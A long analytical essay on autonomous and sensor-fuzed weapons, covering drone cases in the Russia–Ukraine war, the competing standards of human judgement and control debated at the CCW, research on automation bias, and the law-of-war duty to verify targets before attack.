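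According to Beskrestnov, seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. They formed a circle and then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. Long War Journal offers two explanations, both of which assume that the targets were civilian and that the drones found them unaided. The classifier may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its programmers may have deliberately included civilian vehicles among its targets, since soldiers on both sides use them. A better classifier would have prevented the attack only in the first case, because in the second the software worked as intended.

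An operator might also have steered the drones in the May attack, because V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained modems. CSIS, a research centre in Washington, reports this evidence but treats the attack as autonomous. The V2Us recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communications, so nobody could have confirmed their targets after launch. The missing modem does not by itself prove that these drones selected targets, because a drone without a link could fly to a fixed point. But they also carried recognition software, so CSIS's conclusion that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat seems reasonable.

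Attacking with a group of drones adds no safeguard if they all run the same software. If one drone's classifier misclassifies a delivery van as an army lorry, the others probably will too.

In Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, a small Russian winged drone heading for a petrol station crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. After examining this drone and others, Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to a New York Times report relayed in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Even if they are right, the deaths are not evidence that a classifier mistook people for a target, because the drone apparently crashed before reaching its target.

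### Operation Spiderweb and carrier drones

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with small drones. According to the SBU's account in Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*, human operators worked with AI, which helped drones that lost their signal continue along programmed routes, and the warheads of these drones went off at "designated targets". Just Security says that operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while software on the drones could identify and prioritise targets. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, adds in *Inside Ukraine's AI drone strike that cost Russia 7 billion* that developers trained the software's target recognition on aircraft at a museum in Poltava.

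The SBU claimed hits on 41 aircraft. Janes found damage at four of the five bases the SBU had targeted; the attack on the fifth failed because the munitions exploded on the way. Satellite images can show that a bomber burned, but not whether a person or a program selected it.

These were unusually good conditions for a learned profile. The targets were large aircraft parked in the open on military airfields, and the developers could photograph real bombers beforehand. A recognition error would most likely have wasted a drone or hit a less valuable military aircraft. The same error rate would be much more dangerous on a public road.

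The Ukrainian Gogol-M is a carrier drone that takes two smaller attack drones up to about 300 km and releases them near their target. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that the released drones "autonomously identify and destroy targets", including aircraft, air defences and critical infrastructure, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered 'mother drone' for first time*. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, made a similar claim in Militarnyi's *Attacking Enemy With FPV Drones*. Espreso's *Ukrainian military debuts AI-powered GOGOL-M drones against Russian targets* (2025) reports that the manufacturer said the drones had completed their first autonomous attacks, but that it could not yet share verifiable footage. So the public evidence consists of statements by the maker and by officials who were promoting the system.

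If the claims are true, a carrier greatly enlarges the possible search area. The manufacturer told Janes that each attack drone can operate independently for another 10 to 20 km. Even a 10 km radius encloses about five thousand times the area one CBU-105 covers, although the drone's users may set narrower limits. If nobody confirms the target later, activation happens when the carrier is launched, perhaps hours before the strike. An operator who saw the column at launch, as in version A, could then be in the position of version B by the time the attack drones begin to search.

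"Critical infrastructure" is also a poor class for image recognition. A picture may show that a building is a power station, but whether attacking it is legal depends on how the enemy uses it.

### How often nobody confirms the target

The 2026 figures measure how much armed forces use drones, not how often drones choose targets. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports Fedorov's estimate for the battlefield in Ukraine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) puts drones at roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. It also reports that a typical mission with a single small attack drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Human confirmation therefore still seems to be normal.

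Many "AI" drones have no learned target profile. With the Russian Molniya, for example, an operator chooses an object and the software keeps the drone on course if the signal drops. The software follows a contrasting, moving shape without classifying it as a tank or anything else. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025. Counting these launches as autonomous target selection would badly overstate how common autonomous target selection is.

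Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2U drones a day, or 900 to 1,500 a month. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If Russia uses a similar number, the V2U made up less than 1 per cent of its total, and operators may have flown some of those V2Us by hand. The number could have grown a good deal since.

*Defining Autonomy* says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The quoted phrase may refer to a machine that plans a whole mission from a general goal, which a drone would not need to do to choose which lorry to hit.

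Better counts would need records from the armed forces. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a British parliamentary committee in 2023 that open sources generally cannot verify an operator's role in authorising a strike. A munition with no modem is a rare exception, because an operator could not have confirmed the strike after launch.

### Is a learned profile a preset criterion?

The argument that the operator selects the target depends on people having fixed a description that the weapon only checks. A learned profile can meet that condition. Unless the software keeps training during the mission, its parameters do not change after activation, so the same image always gets the same score and the weapon, like a heat sensor, cannot revise its profile. A criterion also does not have to be written down. An officer who orders a sentry to fire on tanks has given a clear instruction, even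 if the sentry could not list the features that make something look like a tank.

A heat sensor applies limits that engineers wrote down. With a classifier, people chose the word "tank" and some pictures, and the weapon applies an unwritten test that agreed with the labels on those pictures. Nobody has measured the limits of that test. The comparison with a sentry only partly resolves this problem, because an officer shares the sentry's idea of a tank and can foresee most of the sentry's mistakes.

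Sari records a widespread assumption that autonomous weapons match sensor data against a profile their operators have defined in advance. With the SPICE-250, the pilot assigns a target type that other people have modelled, which is less than defining a profile.

A profile that stays the same during the attack is preset in the ordinary sense, but this alone does not mean the operator selects the targets. Operators can reasonably claim to have chosen "whatever fits this description" only if they know roughly what fits it. Realistic tests could give them that knowledge even though nobody can read the profile, and an untested update could take it away. This knowledge matters least in version A, where the operator has judged the column itself. In version C, an operator who does not know what the classifier will match has selected very little.

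## Standards of human judgement and control

Nobody can correct a CBU-105 once it is released, so any human judgement about the strike must come before release. There are three main standards for that judgement. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". The CCW expert group used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for years, then changed the wording in its final report of September 2026.

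### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The Department of Defense directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. People who authorise, direct or carry out an attack must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes a US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of one weapon. The primer adds that human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

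The United States' paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the wording as deliberately chosen to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting. The machine does not have to assess whether an object is a military objective, because people can ensure in other ways that it is one.

A CBU-105 crew can meet this standard without being able to intervene after release. But the crew in version C of the column case can claim to meet it too, because they have also decided how, when, where and why to use the bomb. American policy distinguishes C from A through the definition of a specific target group and the extra approvals that follow from it, and the phrase about judgment adds little to that distinction.

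### Meaningful human control

Article 36 brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that inherently operate without such control or that target people, and allows other autonomous weapons only under such control. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without such control.

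Supporters of the phrase differ on what it requires after launch. In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the potential to intervene, and accountability. Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) required an informed and conscious decision, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon in trained hands. Their version does not require anybody to be able to intervene after launch. (Some philosophers instead ask whether the weapon's behaviour tracks human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood it.)

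The crew in A could have meaningful control of a CBU-105 under Horowitz and Scharre's version, but this is doubtful under Roff and Moyes's version because the crew cannot stop the warheads. However, nobody can recall an ordinary artillery shell either, and few people think that gunners lack meaningful control for that reason alone. It seems more sensible to ask how much could change between the last human act and the strike. That is usually not much for an unguided shell or a CBU-105, but it could be a great deal for a Harpy that searches for hours.

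### The expert group's changing phrase

The November 2024 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's December 2025 draft stated only that such judgement and control "is needed" to comply with international law. Acheson reports that by then the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, had moved the reference to judgement and control from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons.

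The term "context-appropriate" left room for people to exercise judgement in advance. In 2025, in den Bosch asked governments whether the law always requires direct control while a system selects and engages a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the alternative he offered, that people can sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects anything. A munition that nobody can recall after launch meets the standard only if governments accept this alternative.

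Pakistan offered the clearest account of judgement and control, as described in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026). Judgement means answering questions such as whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. Setting limits on area, duration and target type also counts as control. By this account, a CBU-105 crew can exercise full judgement and some control, but cannot stop the attack after releasing the weapon.

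In March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Good faith is a weak test for version B, since a crew that releases the munition on a 20-minute-old report may be acting in good faith.

The final report requires "control and human judgement", a new word order in which "human" no longer describes "control". Hankyoreh 21 reports that Portugal, Pakistan and other countries wanted to keep the older order, arguing that "control" by itself could mean control without human involvement. Shortly before the report's adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that Türkiye did not read the new wording as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations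 transcript.

Governments also removed much of the text that gave the phrase its meaning. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the report still affirms the need for human control and judgement but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said that American and Russian diplomats had the requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation deleted during the last 15 hours of talks. According to Hankyoreh 21, the group also dropped a limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously, and the ban on using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

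Israel had argued against that ban. In its view, the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm using the information available before an attack, but does not require anyone to foresee the effects of the weapon itself. The United States called the ban redundant. Austria replied that the ban fully reflected existing law and that nobody had objected to it for years.

Israel is right that a commander has to decide on the information available, but estimating the expected harm requires some idea of how often the weapon fires at the wrong target. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. The commander needs the sensor's error rate, which can be known over a hundred lorries even if the sensor is unpredictable about any one of them.

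### The charge of vagueness

All three standards use an adjective that does not specify how much judgement or control is required. A ministry can call whatever amount its weapon allows "appropriate", and a campaigner can say that no amount is "meaningful".

One reply is that the law of war already depends on words like these. It forbids attacks expected to cause "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions, and armies manage to apply both rules. The reply is fair, but decades of military manuals and some court judgments have interpreted those words, and very little comparable guidance exists for the standards for autonomous weapons.

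Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) accept that "meaningful human control" began as a placeholder, and they derive its content from the ethical and legal arguments against letting machines select and engage targets without people. This makes the standard more precise, but only for those who accept the arguments. The United States defends "appropriate" by arguing that any fixed level of human judgement would suit some weapons badly, since staff may have weeks to plan an attack on a bridge while a ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile. This is a good reason for the level to vary, but a government should still state the level for each weapon.

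The American research organisation CNA (2018) recommended that the CCW talks focus on outcomes, above all on reducing inadvertent engagements, rather than on the exact human role. That role seems less important if fewer civilians die, but a crew has to decide before the outcome is known. There is also no public record of how often the sensors in sensor-fuzed munitions pick the wrong object, so nobody outside the armed forces could check whether a weapon met a standard based on outcomes.

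*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) makes a different criticism, arguing that "control" is the wrong idea because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. It prefers a model based on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, sets the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to use their initiative. The commander of a CBU-105 attack already does something like this. But mission command depends on subordinates being able to hold fire and report back if they find that the column has gone, which a warhead cannot do. The limits that the commander sets in advance therefore have to take the place of a subordinate's initiative.

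### What a judgement before release must rest on

A standard of human judgement is much less open to the charge of vagueness if it lists what the person has to know. For a munition that searches after release, the person has to know four things: what will match the target profile, where the munition can search, how long it will be until the strike, and which civilians are likely to be there. The ICRC has proposed a limit corresponding to each. The limit on target type is in its 2026 working paper, and the others are in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons.

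| What the person must know | The ICRC's proposed limit | A CBU-105 over a road |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only objects that are military by nature, and never people | Military vehicles, though some civilian lorries may match the profile |
| Search area | A limit on geographical scope and on the scale of use | About 6 or 7 hectares |
| Time until the strike | A limit on duration | The bomb's fall and a few seconds of search |
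| Civilians likely to be present | Limits on the situation, such as use only where there are no civilians | Known in A, out of date in B, a guess in C |

The ICRC gives no figures for the limits on area and duration, and neither did the expert group's December 2025 draft. One figure could not suit both a naval mine and an artillery shell, but the omission leaves each government to decide what area is too large.

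The limit on target type is the firmest of the four. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could target people in realistic combat situations without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it fears for wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. The restriction to objects that are military by nature guards against changes of use, but it does not prevent mistaken recognition. For example, a sensor may be unable to distinguish an army lorry, which is military by nature, from a civilian one.

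If governments applied the last limit strictly, even version A could fail it, because one lorry among the tanks would rule out the attack. That would be much stricter than existing law, which accepts some civilian harm if it is not excessive.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) looked for practical elements of human control. Verdict summarises three groups of measures. The first limits the weapon's targets and tasks and includes ways to deactivate it. The second controls the surroundings, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. The third is supervision, so that the user can intervene when necessary. Supervision of a CBU-105 ends at release, so the limits on targets and surroundings have to be tighter to compensate.

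A crew also has to consider area and time together. The bomb covers about 400 metres of road. A lorry at 60 km/h crosses that stretch in 24 seconds, so a crew that looked half a minute ago may know nothing about the lorries there now. A bomb released from 10 km up takes at least 45 seconds to fall, and the lorry can travel 750 metres in that time. Even the crew in A therefore has to check about 750 metres of road beyond each end of the search area to know what the warheads will find. With the 20-minute-old report in B, the distance grows to 20 km in each direction, and for a Harpy that searches for two and a half hours it would be 150 km. Nobody can check that much road, so a weapon that searches for that long is tolerable only if almost no civilian objects match its target profile.

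### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that the sensor triggers an attack on 60 per cent of the armoured vehicles and 20 per cent of the civilian lorries it scans, and that it scans every vehicle in the search area once. In A, the crew can see twelve armoured vehicles and one lorry. In B, half the column has left since the report and three more lorries have arrived. In C, two armoured vehicles happen to be on a road full of ordinary traffic.

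| Version | Armoured vehicles | Lorries | Expected strikes on armour | Expected strikes on lorries | Share of strikes that hit lorries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 3% |
| B | 6 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 18% |
| C | 2 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 63% |

With V armoured vehicles and L lorries, the share in the last column is 0.2L / (0.6V + 0.2L), which simplifies to L / (3V + L). V is multiplied by 3 because the sensor is three times as likely to fire on an armoured vehicle as on a lorry. In A the munition would destroy 36 armoured vehicles for every lorry, and in C it would destroy five lorries for every three armoured vehicles.

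All three versions use the same sensor, so the difference between them comes entirely from the traffic. Only a person can find out about the traffic before release, and the three operators differ in how much they know about it. The operator in A knows the numbers in the first row. The operator in B believes the same numbers, which were right when the scout reported them, and so expects about 3 per cent of the strikes to hit lorries when the true figure is 18 per cent. The operator in C has no numbers.

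Engineers could use a better sensor to bring the share in C down to the level in A, but if the munition were still to fire on 60 per cent of armoured vehicles, they would have to reduce the error rate for lorries from one in five to one in 300. An operator who saw ten lorries on the road in C could hold fire.

The example leaves out damage from fragments and assumes that only one warhead scans each vehicle, although the warheads' search areas may overlap. If two warheads scan each vehicle and their errors are independent, the chance of a strike rises from 60 to 84 per cent for an armoured vehicle and from 20 to 36 per cent for a lorry. Sending more warheads over the same road therefore increases the proportion of mistakes, which rises to 68 per cent in C.

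### Evidence on how people use automated advice

The standards depend on people actually making the judgements assigned to them. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, gives some reason to doubt that they will.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, described as more or less competent, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and the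 description of the adviser also made a difference. This suggests that a short introduction to a weapon's software could make an operator more trusting than no introduction, although the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission decided whether briefly shown targets were enemies or civilians and whether to fire, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent, which is chance level. The targets were deliberately hard to identify, so participants had good reason to welcome advice, but they did not notice that the robot's advice was random.

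In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air-defence systems and several cases in which crews shot down the wrong aircraft. They argue that operators often do not understand how the system classifies targets, know too little about the wider situation, or lack the time to question its output. A human who formally approves each shot may therefore contribute very little to the decision.

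The Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, killing both crew, fits this argument well. The system classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, so the accident was partly a problem with the target profile. The American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, fits less well. Its computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but some of the crew believed it was descending towards them, so more trust in the computers would have helped. A few accidents also cannot show how often crews correctly overrule a system, because those cases rarely lead to an inquiry.

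None of this evidence applies directly to a weapon that nobody supervises in flight. Operators in the experiments and the Patriot battery responded to a machine's classification of one object. A CBU-105 crew never sees a classification, so it cannot accept one too readily. The crew must still decide how far to trust the target profile in general, and one that has heard the bomb "finds tanks" could plausibly look less carefully for lorries, though neither experiment tested this. Researchers could test it by giving officers reports of different ages, describing the sensor as more or less reliable, and recording how often they ask for another look before release.

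Judgement before release may even have the advantage of more time. The Patriot crew had a minute, whereas staff planning an attack on a column may have an hour to study the profile and ask who else uses the road. However, their information gets older while they think.

Automation bias can also enter through that information. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers LLM-based AI agents that merge drone video, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture of the battlefield. A drone might show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message mentions fuel for a different number of lorries. An agent can interpret the discrepancy by itself and decide which sensor to consult next. Davidovic concludes that human judgement becomes ineffectual in that part of the process, and that such agents are incompatible with the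 standards proposed at the CCW.

The conclusion may be too strong for an agent that shows its sources and where they disagree, but the concern applies to the column case. If an agent reports "armoured column, twelve vehicles", the operator may think the situation is version A when the evidence supports only B or C. The final UN text might cover such an agent. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that the text describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Read literally, the new wording could cover sensors and software that only supply information to a weapon. The requirement for human judgement would then apply to the system that reported the column as well as to the bomb.

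## The duty to verify a target and the moment of attack

The Review Conference of November 2026 ended without a mandate for a binding treaty, JURIST reported. Crews that release sensor-fuzed munitions are therefore still bound by the existing law of war, which requires people to check a target before they attack it. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can finish that check before a munition has found its target.

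### The rules on attacks

Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty, any violent act against the enemy counts as an attack, even a defensive one. Article 57 lists what people who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do:

- Verification: they must do everything feasible to check that what they will attack is a military objective.
- Choice of means: they must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.
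- Proportionality: they must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Cancellation: they must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Attackers must also warn civilians where circumstances allow. If several targets would offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

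"Feasible" means practicable, given the humanitarian and military considerations at the time. Sari recounts that the governments drafting the Protocol rejected a duty to "ensure" that targets are military because they thought it unrealistic. An attacker who has done what is feasible to verify a target can therefore be wrong without breaking the rule. States differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation.

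The British military manual applies these duties to anyone with discretion in how an attack proceeds, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier. An aircrew looking at a column has that discretion. A BONUS gun crew firing at coordinates supplied by someone else has much less. Article 57 does not address the designers who wrote the target profile, because they did not plan an attack.

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are among the states that have not joined the Protocol. Customary law, meaning practices that states generally follow and accept as binding, still holds them to most of the same rules. The ICRC lists verification, proportionality and the other precautions as customary rules, and Sari agrees that verification is one. The American manual also tells attackers to review how accurate and reliable their information is, and to confirm that the object they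 attack is the one they intended.

### The ICRC's position

The ICRC counts sensor-fuzed munitions as autonomous weapons, and its argument about them has three steps:

1. The law addresses people, so people must decide whether an attack is lawful. A machine can carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough.
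2. Nobody intervenes after activation, so these judgements have to come earlier. The attack therefore begins at activation.
3. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the search area and the whole time the weapon is active. The user has to allow for changes that are reasonably foreseeable.

The second step relies heavily on the first, because the ICRC treats activation as the moment of attack largely so that a person can make the judgements. A CCW protocol on mines gives the second step some independent support, since it applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine rather than when it explodes. But the protocol made special provision for mines, so it is only weak evidence of what Article 49 means for other weapons.

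In one ICRC example, a user activates a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC considers this an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids outright. It reaches the same conclusion if the user does not know what else might trigger the weapon.

The ICRC also says that a sensor or self-destruct mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. Attackers cannot excuse a missing precaution by pointing to the limits of the weapon they chose. If a crew could use a missile that lets a person watch the target and break off the attack, the law may require the crew to use it instead of a CBU-105.

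### Verification in four parts

Sari divides verification into four parts:

1. Gathering information about a possible target.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the target meets the legal definition of a military objective.
4. Individuation, which means confirming that the particular object about to be struck is the one judged to be a lawful target.

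A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has detected is one. It could be an ice-cream van, to use Sari's example in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026). If the weapon selects the object to attack, there is no particular object to verify at activation. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty to verify at that point, and that the duty continues after the weapon has been released.

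The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which supports the view that verification concerns particular objects. Military manuals and courts treat verification the same way. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked at who was targeted in specific incidents and refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. This counts against a commander in version C of the column case who relies on a road's reputation as a military route. These authorities show that verifying a class of objects is not enough, but they mostly concern targets that people had chosen themselves, so they offer little guidance on whether a sensor may make the last check.

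The table divides the four parts between the people and the CBU-105's warheads.

| Part of verification | A: operator sees the column | B: report is 20 minutes old | C: nobody has seen any vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The operator, by looking | The scout, 20 minutes ago | Intelligence staff, about the road only |
| Assessing reliability | The operator | The crew, who should ask how far the column could have gone | Staff assess a forecast |
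| Legal characterisation | People judge this column | People judge the column as reported | People judge a class of vehicle |
| Individuation | People confirm the group; sensors settle which vehicles | Sensors only, unless the crew looks again | Sensors only |

Weapons also differ in how well their sensors can verify a target. Sari notes that a Harpy responds to a hostile radar's emissions, which are the feature that makes the radar a military target. A weapon with a learned profile relies on visual features that only tend to accompany military objects. The CBU-105 has a fixed profile, but the heat and shape it detects are also only indirect signs that a vehicle is military, so its sensors can confirm much less than a Harpy's.

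### Sari's three objections to the ICRC

Sari's first objection is that technical work and legal judgement cannot be separated as clearly as the ICRC supposes. A sensor that takes readings and compares them with a stored profile already gathers and assesses information, which Article 57 requires the attacker to do.

The ICRC can accept that a machine takes measurements and still reserve the final judgement for people. A gunner who measures range with a laser does not delegate any legal judgement to it. The division between measurement and judgement is fairly clear with a CBU-105. The warhead tests heat and shape, and people decide that anything passing the test on a particular road at a particular time may be attacked. The division would be much harder to maintain for a weapon that ranked targets or estimated civilian harm, because those tasks involve weighing competing considerations.

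Damian Copeland, whose book on legal reviews of autonomous weapons Sari cites, adds that some rules use words for human thought, such as "doubt". Under the Protocol, if there is doubt about an object normally used by civilians, it is presumed to be civilian. Sari answers that a machine follows this rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence is too low. That works only for doubts the machine's designers anticipated. For example, an ambulance built on a military hull matches the CBU-105's target profile, so the warhead would fire.

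The second objection is the point about individuation. If verification concerns the particular object, nobody can finish it before the weapon has found one.

The best answer is that Article 57 requires only what is feasible, so a person who has taken every practicable step before release has met the duty, even if one more check would have been useful. The crew of an ordinary gun cannot confirm what is under the shell when it lands, and few lawyers would say the crew had still not met its duty while the shell was in flight. The ICRC's rule about choosing a different weapon makes this answer harder to use as an excuse.

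A second answer does not depend on feasibility. If the operator knows that the only vehicles in the search area are twelve enemy tanks, any strike on a vehicle there is lawful, whichever tank the sensors find. The same reasoning applies to a CAPTOR mine in deep water that only hostile submarines enter. Identifying the particular target is necessary when the search area may contain both lawful and unlawful targets. The ICRC's strict limits on place, time and target are meant to prevent that situation.

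Sari's third objection is that the ICRC contradicts itself. The ICRC quotes a study warning that classifying objects in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate" a target. It also says that attackers should keep gathering information during the attack where feasible. Sari argues that if the attack begins at activation, only the machine can gather that information.

The Lieber Institute essay does not mention that the ICRC's warning does not fully apply to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because their status rarely changes. This exception supports the ICRC only if governments restrict autonomous weapons to such objects, and the ICRC complained in August 2026 that the expert group had removed this restriction from its draft. People can also gather information during an attack. A drone crew can watch the road while the bomb falls, although it cannot act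 on what it learns. A Harpy flies for hours, during which people could learn something useful. If its operators cannot communicate with it, Sari's objection is strong. The ICRC proposes designing weapons that people can supervise and deactivate, or that at least destroy themselves.

### The view that such weapons are unlawful

Sari objects that the ICRC's position implies that no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. This follows if people must make every legal determination before activating a weapon, but specific targets can only be singled out afterwards. Neither the ICRC nor most governments believe that all autonomous weapons are unlawful.

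Sari reports that Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argued in a 2016 chapter that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law requires attackers to exercise discretion and automated systems cannot. On this view, a more accurate sensor would not make the weapons lawful, just as an official who must consider each application on its merits cannot do so by writing a formula in advance, however good the formula is.

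The argument is strongest for version C, where no person has exercised discretion about any actual vehicle. In A, a person has looked at the column and decided to attack it, which seems to be an exercise of discretion even if the person did not distinguish the fifth tank from the sixth. If the law required a separate decision about each object, it would also be hard to justify firing unguided shells at a group of tanks. Lieblich and Benvenisti could reply that a shell applies no formula, but it is unclear why that should matter to a civilian in a lorry.

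Sari takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that Article 57 does not say a person must carry out each part of verification, so a capable enough machine could in some circumstances carry out all four parts. But if people can feasibly do the work more reliably than the machine, they must do it, other things being equal.

Where legal duties remain after activation, Sari offers three options: the weapon can return control to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack whenever it might harm civilians or their property. A CBU-105 warhead can do none of these because it has no link to the aircrew, cannot weigh harm against advantage, and does not check for civilians. Under both Sari's argument and the ICRC's, the legality of a CBU-105 attack therefore depends in practice on what people checked before release. The two arguments would lead to different conclusions about a future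 munition that could make some of these assessments well.

### What counts as one attack

A CBU-105 bomb releases forty warheads and may hit five vehicles. Lawyers could treat the whole release as one attack, each warhead as an attack, or each strike as an attack. The ICRC takes the third view but holds that each attack begins at activation, so hitting five vehicles would count as five attacks, all of which began when the bomb left the aircraft.

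The start of an attack is also disputed. Some lawyers place it at the moment somebody is directly endangered, which could be when the weapon is activated, when it detects a possible target, or when it selects one to strike. Sari attributes another view to the scholar Diego Mauri, that an attack starts when the weapon releases force against a selected target. These moments are about a minute apart for a CBU-105 but could be months apart for CAPTOR. Sari also cites Jonathan Kwik, who traces much of the disagreement over autonomous weapons to the scope of an "attack". If each firing is a separate attack, the rules would in effect exclude autonomous weapons, presumably because nobody plans or decides on each firing.

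The choice affects proportionality. Suppose a bus carrying thirty civilians has stopped beside the last of twelve tanks, and a strike on that tank would kill everyone on the bus. As in the earlier invented example, the munition strikes 60 per cent of the armoured vehicles.

| Unit of attack | Expected advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Deaths per tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole release | 7.2 tanks | 18 | 2.5 |
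| Each warhead, if nobody can predict where it will land | 0.18 tanks | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| The strike on the last tank | 1 tank | 30 | 30 |

The law sets no acceptable ratio, but a commander could defend the figure for the whole release much more easily than the figure for the last tank. Counting by warhead makes no difference, because each of the forty has the same prospects before release. It would make a difference if the crew could tell which warheads would land near the bus.

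Treating each strike as a separate attack also changes which rule applies when a warhead directly hits a civilian lorry. If the release is one attack on a column, the lorry is incidental damage, and the crew weighs it against the military advantage of destroying the tanks. If each strike is an attack, this one had no military objective and so no advantage to weigh, and the test is whether the crew did enough to verify its targets. The ICRC's harsh criticism of using such weapons among civilian vehicles fits this second approach.

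Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, maintain that attackers should assess military advantage for the attack "as a whole", and the same position appears in the American manual. The ICRC accepts this for related strikes within a definite operation, such as several loitering munitions attacking the radars of one air-defence system. Destroying a column with one bomb seems to qualify, but hitting unconnected vehicles on the same road over an afternoon would not.

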